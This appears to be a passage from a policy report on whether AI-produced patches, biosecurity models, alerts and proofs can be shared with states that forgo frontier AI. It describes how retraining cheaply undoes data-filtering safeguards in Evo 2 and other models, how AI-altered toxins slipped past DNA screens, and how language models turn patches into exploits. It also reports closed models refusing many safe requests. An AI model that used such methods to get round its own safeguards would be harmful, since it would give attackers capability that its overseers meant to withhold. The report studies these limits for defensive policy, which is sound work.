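Murphy and Stone describe "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Such organisations often escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Obscurity protects them less now that each additional attack takes less effort with AI.

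Help with writing patches does little for defenders when a patch already exists. In March 2017 the American credit agency Equifax was warned about a flaw in its web software and updated most of its systems within days, but it missed one old application. Attackers began exploiting that application in May, went unnoticed for 76 days, and stole records on about 148 million people. An AI that kept an up-to-date list of the company's systems might have found the forgotten one. However, an attacker only needs such a tool to work on somebody's network. Murphy and Stone point out that every organisation has to fit the tool to its own network, which takes staff and money.

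Murphy and Stone wrote about companies, and before Mythos existed, but many ministries have the same weaknesses. Helping those ministries list their machines and install patches might do more good than giving them a better tool for finding flaws. It would also help attackers less, provided the list stayed secret.

### One model, two uses at the NSA

The NSA has reportedly considered Mythos for both of its roles, defence and foreign intelligence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using the model even though its parent department, the Defense Department, had blacklisted Anthropic. It was unclear how the NSA was using Mythos, but most other organisations with access were looking for flaws in their own systems.

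TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA also began by using Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's. The *Financial Times* reported that by June the agency had begun to explore using the model in offensive operations. TechSpot, summarising the same report, says Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to guide its use of Mythos and adapt the model to particular tasks. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into foreign networks. Neither the agency nor the company appears to have confirmed any use in a live operation, and the reports do not say whether the engineers changed the model or only the tools around it.

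If the reports are right, the NSA did not need a separate attack model, and its defensive work would have taught its staff a lot about using Mythos for attack. A recipient's intelligence service could learn the same way. The recipient would also have to consider that the provider's government might be using a less restricted version of the same model against it.

### The measurement that is missing

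The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it uncertain whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more. To settle this for a particular tool, researchers would have to measure how much it helps attackers and defenders under the same restrictions. Existing studies each do part of this.

Saebo and colleagues tested the closed models with their providers' normal filters on. The open-weight models completed 62–68% of the requests the researchers considered safe and 59–64% of the risky ones. Five closed models completed no risky requests, but they also refused 28–62% of the safe ones. None of the requests was for a patch.

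Heldt and colleagues tested patches as well as attacks. On 209 publicly known memory flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex managed 161 attacks and 175 repairs, so nearly all of the newer model's advantage was in attack. On five sets of tasks whose solutions had never been public, the open-weight model K3 averaged 0.52 out of 1 for attack and 0.13 for repair, and GLM-5.3, also open-weight, averaged 0.59 and 0.32. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher for repair (0.23) than for attack (0.13).

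The two roles had different scoring rules, so a higher attack score does not prove that a model helps attackers more than defenders, though these results appear to count against model transfer. OpenAI's filters may also have lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's attack score. The study measured what the AI systems did alone, which may differ from how much they help a person.

A better trial would randomly assign the tool to some attacking and defending teams and compare each with similar teams without it. A defence would count as successful only once the repaired software was running on the hospital's servers, and an attack only if it worked against servers like those. The defenders would include both a well-staffed national agency and a ministry with three engineers. Researchers would run the trial once through a hosted service with its usual filters, and again with the weights on the teams' own machines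 and the safeguards removed. If the small ministry gained more than its attackers only with the hosted service, the provider would have a good reason to offer that ministry the service and keep the weights to itself.

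## Whether biosecurity AI can protect without helping to cause harm

An AI that finds a software flaw has already done part of an attacker's work. Defensive and offensive work often overlap less in biology. For example, a program that recognises a dangerous virus in a hospital sample compares its genetic sequence with known sequences, and stealing the program would bring no one closer to making the virus. Even a person with a harmful design needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, whereas an exploit can run as soon as someone has written it. A state that forgoes frontier AI could therefore receive some biosecurity models outright with little risk.

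In design tasks, protective and harmful uses rely on the same knowledge. Researchers who want a vaccine to keep working need to predict which mutations would help a virus escape the body's antibodies. Anyone who wanted the virus to escape would want the same prediction, so a developer can't teach a model what vaccine researchers need without also teaching it what an attacker would want.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, point out that an ineffective vaccine does more damage than an ineffective weapon. A malicious user can therefore tolerate a model that is wrong too often for a vaccine developer to use, so a model too unreliable for medicine may still be unsafe to share.

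### From forecasting to vaccine design

In rough order of overlap with harmful work, from least to most, the main protective tools are these:

| Tool | Protective use | Overlap with harmful work | Form of sharing that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak forecasting | Spots unusual illness in clinic reports or sewage samples | Very low, because the model learns how disease spreads and not how to alter it | Model transfer |
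| Sample identification | Names the pathogen in a sample, or finds genes that resist antibiotics | Low | Model transfer |
| DNA order screening | Stops companies from making dangerous sequences | Low for the software, higher for the hazard list behind it | Software updates, or a hosted service that hides the list, such as SecureDNA |
| General protein design | Produces candidate drugs, antibodies and enzymes | Moderate, because similar methods can redesign a toxin | Hosted service, or transfer of a model with limits built in |
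| Viral prediction and vaccine design | Anticipates how a virus will change and what the immune system should target | High | Finished designs, or a hosted service for vetted scientists |

A general-purpose model doesn't fit on any one row, because it can both summarise clinic reports and advise on virology experiments. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black cite evidence that AI agents can now also operate specialised biology models, which lets people use those models who could not have done so alone.

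The top two rows are easy to include in a bargain because they need no vetting and little monitoring. The disagreement is over the bottom two, and resolving it depends on whether a developer can build a model that is good at protective biology and stays bad at the rest.

### What a developer can leave out

Many biology models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. A user enters a sequence and gets back a prediction or a new sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such models cannot recognise intent or refuse a request. Without refusals, they lack one of the main barriers to misuse that chatbots have.

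One remaining barrier is for the operator of a hosted service to restrict what it accepts. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the public server for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not allow predictions for certain viral proteins. That kind of limit no longer applies once the model runs on someone else's machines. The other barrier is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

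In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this second option on language models. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One used the full collection, and for others the researchers first removed documents related to dangerous biology. Their strict filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which came to 8–9% of the documents. In a gentler version, they used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in the last stage of training, which lowered the share removed at that stage to about 5%.

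The researchers then tested the models with questions on subjects close to bioweapons work but fairly harmless. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could get right from the answer options alone. In a second test, they had the models rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that harder test, and they showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

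O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them further on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, in about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models whose safeguards developers had added after the main training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the added safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. This second result matters more to an honest recipient, because it suggests that a ministry could probably adapt a filtered model to its own paperwork without breaking the safeguard by accident.

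Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary of a relevant scientific paper. Adding another safeguard after training blocked this, but combining retraining with supplied documents defeated every defence the researchers tried.

O'Brien and colleagues see a use for this weakness. A provider could host a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a library of sensitive research only when a trusted user logs in. Virologists in a state that forgoes frontier AI could then get expert help, while the rest of their ministry used the filtered model alone. This only works if the model stays on the provider's machines, because a state that held the weights could connect the model to any library.

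The experiment provides much less evidence about defensive value. The researchers checked that the filtered models retained knowledge of high-school and college biology, but left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of general ability because these overlapped too much with what they had tried to remove. A filtered model can evidently still help a biology student, but nobody tested whether it could help a virologist in the first week of an outbreak.

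### What further training restores

Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California and several partners, is the best-known biology model with data deliberately left out of its training. It learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, but kept those that infect bacteria. The weights are open, so Evo 2 also shows what happens to such a limit when a model is shared as widely as possible.

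The model still has several protective uses. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* describes identifying mutations that cause disease and designing viruses that kill bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, used the unmodified model to find antibiotic resistance in mixed genetic samples. The model scored between 0.89 and 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But these uses mostly concern bacteria and human genes, and the model's gap is in human viruses.

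Further training closes part of that gap. Black and colleagues retrained Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans, then tested how well it could predict which mutations help the Covid-19 virus evade antibodies. That virus was in neither the original training data nor the retraining data. The original model did no better than guessing. Retraining produced only a weak recovery, to 0.59 on the same scale, compared with 0.8 for a specialised public tool. On twelve other unseen viruses, the improvement was too small to distinguish statistically from that of a comparison model retrained on viruses that infect bacteria.

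Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that retraining quickly restored Evo 2's performance on viruses closely related to those in the new data, but helped much less with more distant ones. Even before retraining, the model's internal workings held some useful information about human viruses. In March 2026 an AI engineer with no background in biology broadly repeated the retraining in a weekend, using an AI coding agent and spending about $760. Righetti and colleagues judge the danger low because better models for such tasks are already public.

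None of these studies could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. In October, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* by training models with and without data filtering. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and predicted the effects of mutations in proteins. The researchers compared those predictions with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that reaches 1 when the two rankings agree completely.

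| Gain in correlation from the smallest model to the largest | Trained on everything | Trained without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Viral proteins | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Other proteins | +0.232 | +0.231 |

The filter lowered the models' average performance on viruses, as its designers intended, and the effect was greater in larger models. At the largest size, however, one family of viruses accounted for most of the drop, and scores for some other families hardly changed.

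Data filtering can be cheap to reverse. Retraining the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for at most about $80 of computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100, provided the attacker already had suitable text. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for very large models, but nobody has shown that yet. Monitoring computing power would not help, because restoring the protein model took at most 2.4 × 10^19 operations, about 400 times fewer than the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval.

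Honest users could also undo the exclusion by accident. Suppose a health ministry received Evo 2 and trained it further on viruses from its own patients to track a local outbreak. This would be a sensible defensive project, but researchers used the same procedure to get round the exclusion. The *Wikipedia* result doesn't show that such training would be safe, because the ministry would be adding the kind of data the filter had removed.

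After an ordinary transfer, a data filter mainly stops people who make little effort to get around it. The filter would hold up better on sealed hardware, where the recipient cannot retrain the model, or on the provider's own servers. Maiwald and colleagues also mention a newer method that confines the sensitive knowledge to one part of the model during training, so the developer can remove it. A provider could then offer the complete model to vetted scientists as a hosted service and hand over the reduced version. This would suit an agreement to forgo frontier AI fairly well, but a recipient might still be able to retrain its copy.

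Controlling data may prevent more harm than controlling models. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 might cost as little as $50,000 on today's hardware, whereas the public collection of protein structures it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to build. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed data from a given family of viruses to perform well on it, so withholding new data could limit what models can do. But much of the existing data is already public, and a state may have its own. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders cannot easily judge what a model could learn from data that a government controls.

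All these studies define success in an awkward way. Maiwald and colleagues count a filter as effective when the model gets worse at predicting mutations in viral proteins. Vaccine researchers need that skill, and Black and colleagues accept that limiting a model's abilities with viruses could slow vaccine design. For the bottom row of the ranking, a better filter may make the model less useful.

### A fix for DNA screening

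The DNA screening fix that Microsoft and its partners reported in October 2025 is a good example of sharing a defence while restricting the knowledge behind it. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began the project in autumn 2023 by trying to disguise known toxins with freely available design tools. They generated about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins, so it is not known how many would have worked.

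The screening tools caught nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the altered variants. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the variants; others did better. Microsoft and its partners worked confidentially for ten months and delayed publication until companies had widely adopted the fixes.

After the fixes, the tools caught an average of 72% of all the variants. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues get a higher figure, 97%, by counting only the variants that computer measures rated more likely to keep working as toxins. The 97% matters more for safety, because a variant that no longer works as a toxin poses little threat, but it depends on those measures being right. The 23% is for one tool and the 72% is an average of several,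 so the improvement was probably smaller than those two numbers suggest.

Publishing the full methods would have helped other scientists check the work, but it might also have helped someone misuse them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a compromise in which the journal *Science* published the paper and a non-profit, IBBIS (the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science), took charge of the sensitive data and code. Scientists who want access must state their identity, employer and purpose. An expert committee reviews each request, and approved users sign agreements that include secrecy terms. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard, and the rules allow its release once the danger has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

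Output sharing works well here because a DNA company could install the update without learning how to disguise a toxin. Experts from a state that forgoes frontier AI could apply to IBBIS to examine the evidence, which is more than most governments got with the encryption warning of December 2026. An agreement could also give such states seats on the reviewing committee, so that they had a say in who counted as a legitimate scientist.

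The case was also easy because the threat was hypothetical, there was time to act, and the few firms that could fix the problem wanted to cooperate. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. The update does nothing at companies that don't screen orders, but a state that forgoes frontier AI could close that gap at home by making screening compulsory, which costs far less than an AI programme.

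### A patch in hours, a vaccine in months

Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* reports that Horvitz imagined screening fixes arriving like Windows updates, quietly and all the time. Once a fix exists, a company can install it within hours and apply it to every later order. Preparation took much longer, ten months, but better AI might well shorten that.

Other biological outputs depend much more on what the recipient already has. In January 2020 researchers in Berlin designed a test for the new coronavirus, and the World Health Organization published their instructions within days of the genome's release. Laboratories with standard equipment could start testing within weeks. Many poorer countries had trained staff but spent months trying to buy the chemicals for the test, because richer countries were buying them too.

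Vaccines are slower still. An AI that had designed Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine instantly would have saved only two days out of about eleven months. AI could save more time by choosing a candidate that is less likely to fail in trials, or one that existing factories can make and that doesn't need deep freezing. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, wants to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of a new pathogen being identified. Even then, people would still have to make and ship billions of doses and find nurses to give them.

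A free vaccine design can be very useful to a country with factories to make it. Scientists at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine shared a Covid-19 vaccine design without patents, and the Indian manufacturer Biological E turned it into Corbevax. India authorised it in December 2021 and later gave it to tens of millions of children. African countries import about 99% of the vaccines they use. Most of them would need a foreign factory to make a vaccine from a shared design, and that factory's government might want the first doses. In spring 2021, when its own cases surged, India held back exports of another Covid-19 vaccine that many poorer countries had been relying on.

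A restraining state without manufacturing should therefore ask for doses, or for reserved time at a named factory, and treat the vaccine design as a small part of the package. It would also need trial results that its regulator could trust. An AI company cannot promise much of this because it doesn't own vaccine plants, but its government might be able to, through purchasing contracts and export controls. Until the state has those commitments, forecasting models and screening updates would probably protect it more than even the best vaccine-design model, since they need no factory.

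### Testing usefulness and resistance together

Research so far has measured which capabilities filters remove and how easily retraining restores them, but it has barely measured what defenders lose. A better study would train pairs of much larger models, identical except for the filter, and give them to vaccine researchers, hospital laboratories and outbreak analysts without telling them which version they had. The tasks would have to include virology, with harmless stand-ins for dangerous viruses in any laboratory work.

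Other teams would then try to restore the missing skills, using AI coding agents and budgets from $100 to perhaps $1 million. They would try once with public data alone and once with restricted collections. A third group would act as an honest ministry and train the model on local outbreak samples, to test whether ordinary use brought the hazardous skills back.

Providers could safely share far more than they can today if filtered models stayed useful for vaccine work and a million dollars of retraining could not undo the filtering. Nothing published so far suggests that both conditions hold for viral design. For resistance detection and general protein work, a filtered model may already be useful enough. The remaining uncertainty is how much a retrained model would add to tools that anyone can download.

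Answering that requires a measurement that does not exist yet. Black and colleagues call for tests designed to rule out harm and sensitive enough for a pass to be informative. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark for such models links a change in score to a change in biological risk. A provider therefore knows that a recipient could restore a test score for $80, but not how much closer that would bring anyone to a weapon.

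## What attackers learn from shared patches and alerts

Sharing a patch can help attackers, because many machines go without it for weeks after it comes out. If a provider publishes a fix for a hospital records program, every hospital that hasn't installed it still has the flaw, and attackers now have a good idea where to look. The case for sharing only outputs rests on the assumption that a patch reveals one flaw, which attackers can't use on patched machines, so it is weaker while many machines remain unpatched.

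Patch diffing works because security fixes usually change only a small part of a program. If the new version rejects very long laboratory results and the old one accepted them, long results probably triggered the flaw. The attacker still has to find an input that reaches the faulty code, then use the resulting error to take control of the machine. Hospitals that were slow to install patches used to benefit from the time this took.

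### How quickly a patch becomes an attack

Software could do much of the first step long before language models existed. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues gave their system the old and updated versions of five Microsoft programs. For each one, it produced an input that triggered the flaw the update fixed, typically within minutes. They counted any such input as an exploit, so an attacker might have needed more work to take over a machine.

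Language models have made progress on that second step. In 2024 Richard Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when given their official public descriptions, but only one without them. In 2025 Saad Ullah and colleagues built CVE-GENIE, which starts from entries in the public catalogue of known flaws and rebuilds the vulnerable software. It produced checked exploits for 428 of 841 recent flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. The same year, the security researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported producing exploits in 10 to 15 minutes for about a dollar each, though this was a demonstration and not a test on a fixed set of flaws.

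Harder targets take longer to exploit. In January 2026 the researcher Sean Heelan gave AI agents a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked them to write exploits that got past various protections. The hardest took about three hours and $50. Models are also improving quickly. Mythos Preview made a tenfold gain over its predecessor on ExploitGym.

These success rates are hard to compare, because a flaw in a simple web application is often much easier to exploit than one in a browser. They are also a poor measure of reliability, because an exploit that works on a test machine may only crash a real hospital's server.

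Real attacks can now follow a patch very quickly. When the website software Drupal fixed a critical flaw in March 2018, about two weeks passed before a working exploit became public. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a control panel that web-hosting companies use, disclosed a flaw that gave outsiders full control of a server. *Reverse-Engineering CVE-2026-41940 (SessionScribe)* (MacDonald, 2026) reports that a security researcher published a working exploit by the end of the same day. The difference may not be due to AI, since skilled people could sometimes work this fast before.

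cPanel later reported in *CVE-2026-41940* (2026) that over 98% of servers were running an updated version, which is unusually good. Even so, a webhosting.today (2026) update on 4 May, six days after the fix, described attacks on government and military sites in the Philippines and government sites in Laos.

### What thirteen days are worth

Suppose administrators patch half of the remaining unpatched machines every 30 days. After *t* days, the unpatched share is 2^(−*t*/30), which is about 98% on day 1 and 72% on day 14. If AI helps an attacker finish an exploit on day 1 instead of day 14, the attacker can target roughly another quarter of all the machines.

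This difference affects some recipients more than others. The table compares three organisations that patch at different speeds. Exposure here means how long an average machine stays unpatched once an exploit exists.

| Time to patch half of the remaining machines | Unpatched on day 1 | Unpatched on day 14 | Exposure if the exploit arrives on day 1 | Extra exposure compared with day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
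| 3 days (well-staffed agency) | 79% | 4% | 3 days | 3 days |
| 30 days (average organisation) | 98% | 72% | 42 days | 11 days |
| 90 days (ministry with few engineers) | 99% | 90% | 129 days | 12 days |

The well-staffed agency loses the most in one sense, because it used to finish nearly all its patching before the attack came, but it recovers within days. The ministry was already badly exposed, and the faster exploit adds twelve days to an exposure of almost four months. A provider that sent both of them the same patch at the same moment would protect the agency much better than the ministry.

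The model also assumes that every machine eventually gets patched. If half are never patched, the unpatched share is 99% on day 1 and 86% on day 14, and it never falls below 50%. In that case, publishing a fix may do lasting harm to the people who cannot install it.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. In 2024 one of its developers noticed that running out of memory at the wrong moment could corrupt PHP's internal data. Nobody knew how to exploit this, and every proposed repair either broke existing software or created new problems. The small security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the long delay in fixing the flaw "a structural failure".

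AI-assisted audits ended the delay. On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported that an outsider could use the problem to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz followed within two weeks. When several teams can find the same flaw within two weeks of each other, keeping it quiet offers little protection, because an attacker may find it too.

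The PHP team planned to release fixes for this and a related flaw on 22 October. It gave them in advance to distributors, the companies and projects that package software for users. The plan then came apart in public. Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, and Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, describe most of what happened (times are UTC):

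- **20 October, about 15:00.** The flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, with a wrong release time and an exaggerated severity score but no technical details.
- **20 October, about 20:00.** Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. It deleted the video, but copies spread and sped up other people's attempts.
- **21 October, early.** Chainguard, one of the distributors, published software containing the fix. Attackers could now study it while other users were still waiting.
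- **21 October, 14:00.** PHP released the fixes, a day ahead of schedule.

If the team had published at the first rumour, many users would have had no easy way to install the fixes, because distributors were still packaging them.

Somebody may have known about the two flaws, which researchers named PHP2Shell, even earlier. Amazon runs decoy servers that record attacks, and it found exploitation attempts dating from 17 October, as Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

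Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October as a precaution. Japanese banks did the same, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October.

CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) helps explain the gap between attempts and break-ins. CrowdSec, which runs a network of security sensors, saw 1,187 internet addresses try to exploit the flaws between 21 and 25 October. Half of them sent only one request, although known techniques required several to the same server. No public exploit worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. The firm Trail of Bits said it had built one that did, but kept it private.

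By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation of the flaws, but a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* notes that he had set the servers up to favour the attacker. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that the flaws were used in a break-in at a European government agency. That day CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, confirmed that attackers were exploiting the flaws and gave federal agencies until Thursday to respond, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*.

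A more serious attack had already happened. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes findings that the Israeli firm Dream released two days later. On 25 October, four days after the fix, a group with suspected links to China took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Three belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where the group then stole login credentials.

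The attackers had written their own exploit for one company's firewalls. They found about 19,000 of these firewalls online and narrowed them to 240 suitable targets. Dream recovered nearly 40 scripts that appeared to be partly AI-written, along with an attack tool set up to use models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. The attackers also had Anthropic's Claude Code installed on their machines.

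The firewalls ran PHP 8.0.30, but the PHP project patches only version 8.2 and later. The firewalls' owners depended on the manufacturer for a fix, while attackers could learn from the PHP project's public patch. This may be common. One analysis that Greig cites found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions the project no longer supports. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

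On 30 October Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. But on 23 November Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported that a related flaw had reopened the route into PHP. Researchers and attackers often examine code near a recent fix because the developers may have missed a similar mistake. In December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted. The absence of mass attacks does not settle the question, because the shutdowns and hurried patching may have helped prevent them.

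The case is only moderately reassuring for a state that relies on shared patches. Most unpatched websites survived because the flaws were hard to exploit reliably and several people who could do so kept their methods private. The parties to an agreement can't count on either being true next time.

### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Advance notice could help slower recipients catch up, but any recipient could leak it. Microsoft has dealt with this problem since 2008 through its Active Protections Program, which gives member security companies details of flaws before the patches come out so their products can start blocking attacks immediately. Members have received these details between a day and two weeks ahead, depending on their standing. The details have included technical descriptions and, for some flaws, proof-of-concept code.

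In July 2025 attackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. A Vietnamese researcher had demonstrated the original flaws privately at a hacking contest in May. Microsoft released patches on 8 July and later dated the first attempted attacks to 7 July. Dustin Childs, whose team at the security company Trend Micro ran the contest, said that programme members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. He thought a member had probably leaked the details.

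Microsoft attributed the early attacks to groups based in China and investigated whether details of the flaws had leaked from its programme. The timing is suspicious but does not prove a leak, because attackers could have found the flaws themselves. The later attacks may not have required a leak either, because attackers could have studied the first patches, which were incomplete, and worked out how to get round them.

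Microsoft had reason to take the suspicion seriously, having expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, in 2012 for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Since 2021 Chinese rules have also required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within 48 hours of learning about them. In August 2025 Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries with such reporting duties, including China. Those members would instead get a general written description when the patch came out.

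A state that forgoes frontier AI could face the same restriction because of a law it passed years earlier. To get fuller notice, it might have to exempt such warnings from its reporting rules and keep them from its intelligence service. It could reasonably ask the provider's government to do the same. In 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was telling American intelligence agencies about flaws before releasing fixes.

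Leaks become much more likely as membership grows. If, for illustration, each recipient had an independent 1% chance of leaking a particular warning, the chance of a leak would be about 18% with twenty recipients and 63% with a hundred. No vetting process can rule out leaks from a large group. In the PHP case, a security firm and a distributor, both trusted participants, let information out without help from any government.

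The content of a notice matters as much as who receives it. Telling a health ministry that an urgent update for its web servers will arrive on Thursday at 14:00 lets it call in engineers and prepare backups, and gives an attacker little to work with. Drupal and the encryption project OpenSSL already announce some critical releases this way. A national response team that could install a temporary block might get more detail, perhaps a day ahead. Few recipients need proof-of-concept code before the patch exists, except companies that must test whether their products stop the attack. The provider could also word each copy slightly differently to help trace leaks.

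### What a detection signature gives away

An attacker who obtains a detection signature learns what to change. If it lists an internet address, the attacker can rent another. If it identifies a malicious file by its hash, changing one character in the file defeats it. A signature that describes behaviour, such as a hospital's records server suddenly copying every patient's file to a foreign machine, is harder to avoid because the attacker must find another way to do the job. It also causes more false alarms, since the hospital may be copying the files as a backup.

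Attackers can learn to evade a signature without reading it if they can test against it. Until 2017, a criminal service called Scan4you let customers check their malicious files against dozens of antivirus programs and keep changing them until none raised an alarm. The organisations that run indicator-sharing platforms can limit who downloads a signature, but it must eventually reach the machines that use it. Hosting the detector would limit such testing, but the recipient would have to send its traffic abroad.

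Signatures for unpatched flaws are riskier because they also suggest where the flaw is. CrowdSec published its rule for blocking the PHP attacks 3 hours and 47 minutes before the fix was available. The rule gave defenders useful protection, but anyone who read it could also learn what a suspicious request looked like. Publishing was probably sensible, since details had already leaked. For a flaw that is still secret, the provider would do better to give the rule only to the operators of large web filters, who can protect many sites without showing them the rule.

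### Proofs that contain no flaw

Some outputs give attackers almost nothing. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). One proof covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips. It shows that these programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, provided they run one task at a time.

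A proof of this kind rules out a class of flaws without revealing a specific flaw. The recipient can run the proof checker on its own machines, so it need not trust Claude or Anthropic about the reasoning. An expert still has to confirm that the proof covers the right property and the software version in use.

These proofs still disclose some information. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could prove a library safe, and anyone can compare the code before and after those fixes. Attackers can also learn from a proof's limits. If it covers only inputs up to a certain size, an attacker may start with larger ones. But this is a much weaker clue than a patch, because the larger inputs may not trigger any bug.

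Proofs would suit a state with few engineers if they came with ready-to-install software. They help less with software the state already runs. Proving anything about a tax program from 2004 requires its source code and a precise account of what it should do, and these may no longer exist. Most outputs in a sharing agreement would therefore still be patches.

### Slower attacks or faster repairs

A provider can try to keep attackers from understanding a patch, or get it installed before attackers understand it. Faster installation reduces exposure more, according to the exposure calculation. For an average organisation, delaying an exploit from day 1 to day 14 lowers the unpatched share when the exploit appears from 98% to 72%. If automatic updates patched half of the remaining machines every day, 50% would be unpatched on day 1 and less than 1% after a week.

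WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, turned on forced automatic updates when it fixed a pair of dangerous flaws in July 2026, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Forced updates protect small sites whose owners may never read a security notice. Automatic updates are less suitable for a hospital that must test changes first, and a faulty update can disable many machines at once. They also don't help a device whose maker no longer supports it, such as an old firewall.

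Releasing a fix to everyone at once prevents well-connected customers from getting it while others remain exposed. Brumley and colleagues suggested sending everyone an encrypted patch in advance, then publishing the short key that unlocks it. This would work well for a program with a single maker, such as the hospital records system. It would have been harder for PHP, because distributors needed to read the fix to package it. Hospitals would also have to wait for the key before testing the patch, so they would not all be protected at the same time.

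Another approach is to bundle a security fix with dozens of routine changes, which makes it harder to spot. This probably delayed attackers longer when people had to read each change. An AI can examine all of them quickly, and open-source projects usually make their changes in public anyway. Bundling also hides the urgency from administrators and gives a hospital more changes to test before it can install the fix. Bundling is the least promising of these remedies for a state with few engineers.

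Providers can also delay publishing technical details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally waits 30 days after a prompt fix before publishing its technical account. Withholding exploit code does little harm to defenders, but without the list of affected versions they couldn't decide what to patch. Delay is also becoming less useful as AI gets better at working out a flaw from the patch alone. A sensible default would be to publish the affected versions, the urgency and a harmless test for the flaw immediately, and to keep the exploit private for a month.

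The most useful addition to a promise of patches may be money and staff to help restraining states install them. An agreement could set a target, such as patching 90% of hospital servers within seven days of a critical release, and pay for the engineers and replacement equipment needed to meet it. Reaching 90% in seven days means patching half of the remaining unpatched machines about every two days, which is faster than the rate of the well-staffed agency in the table.

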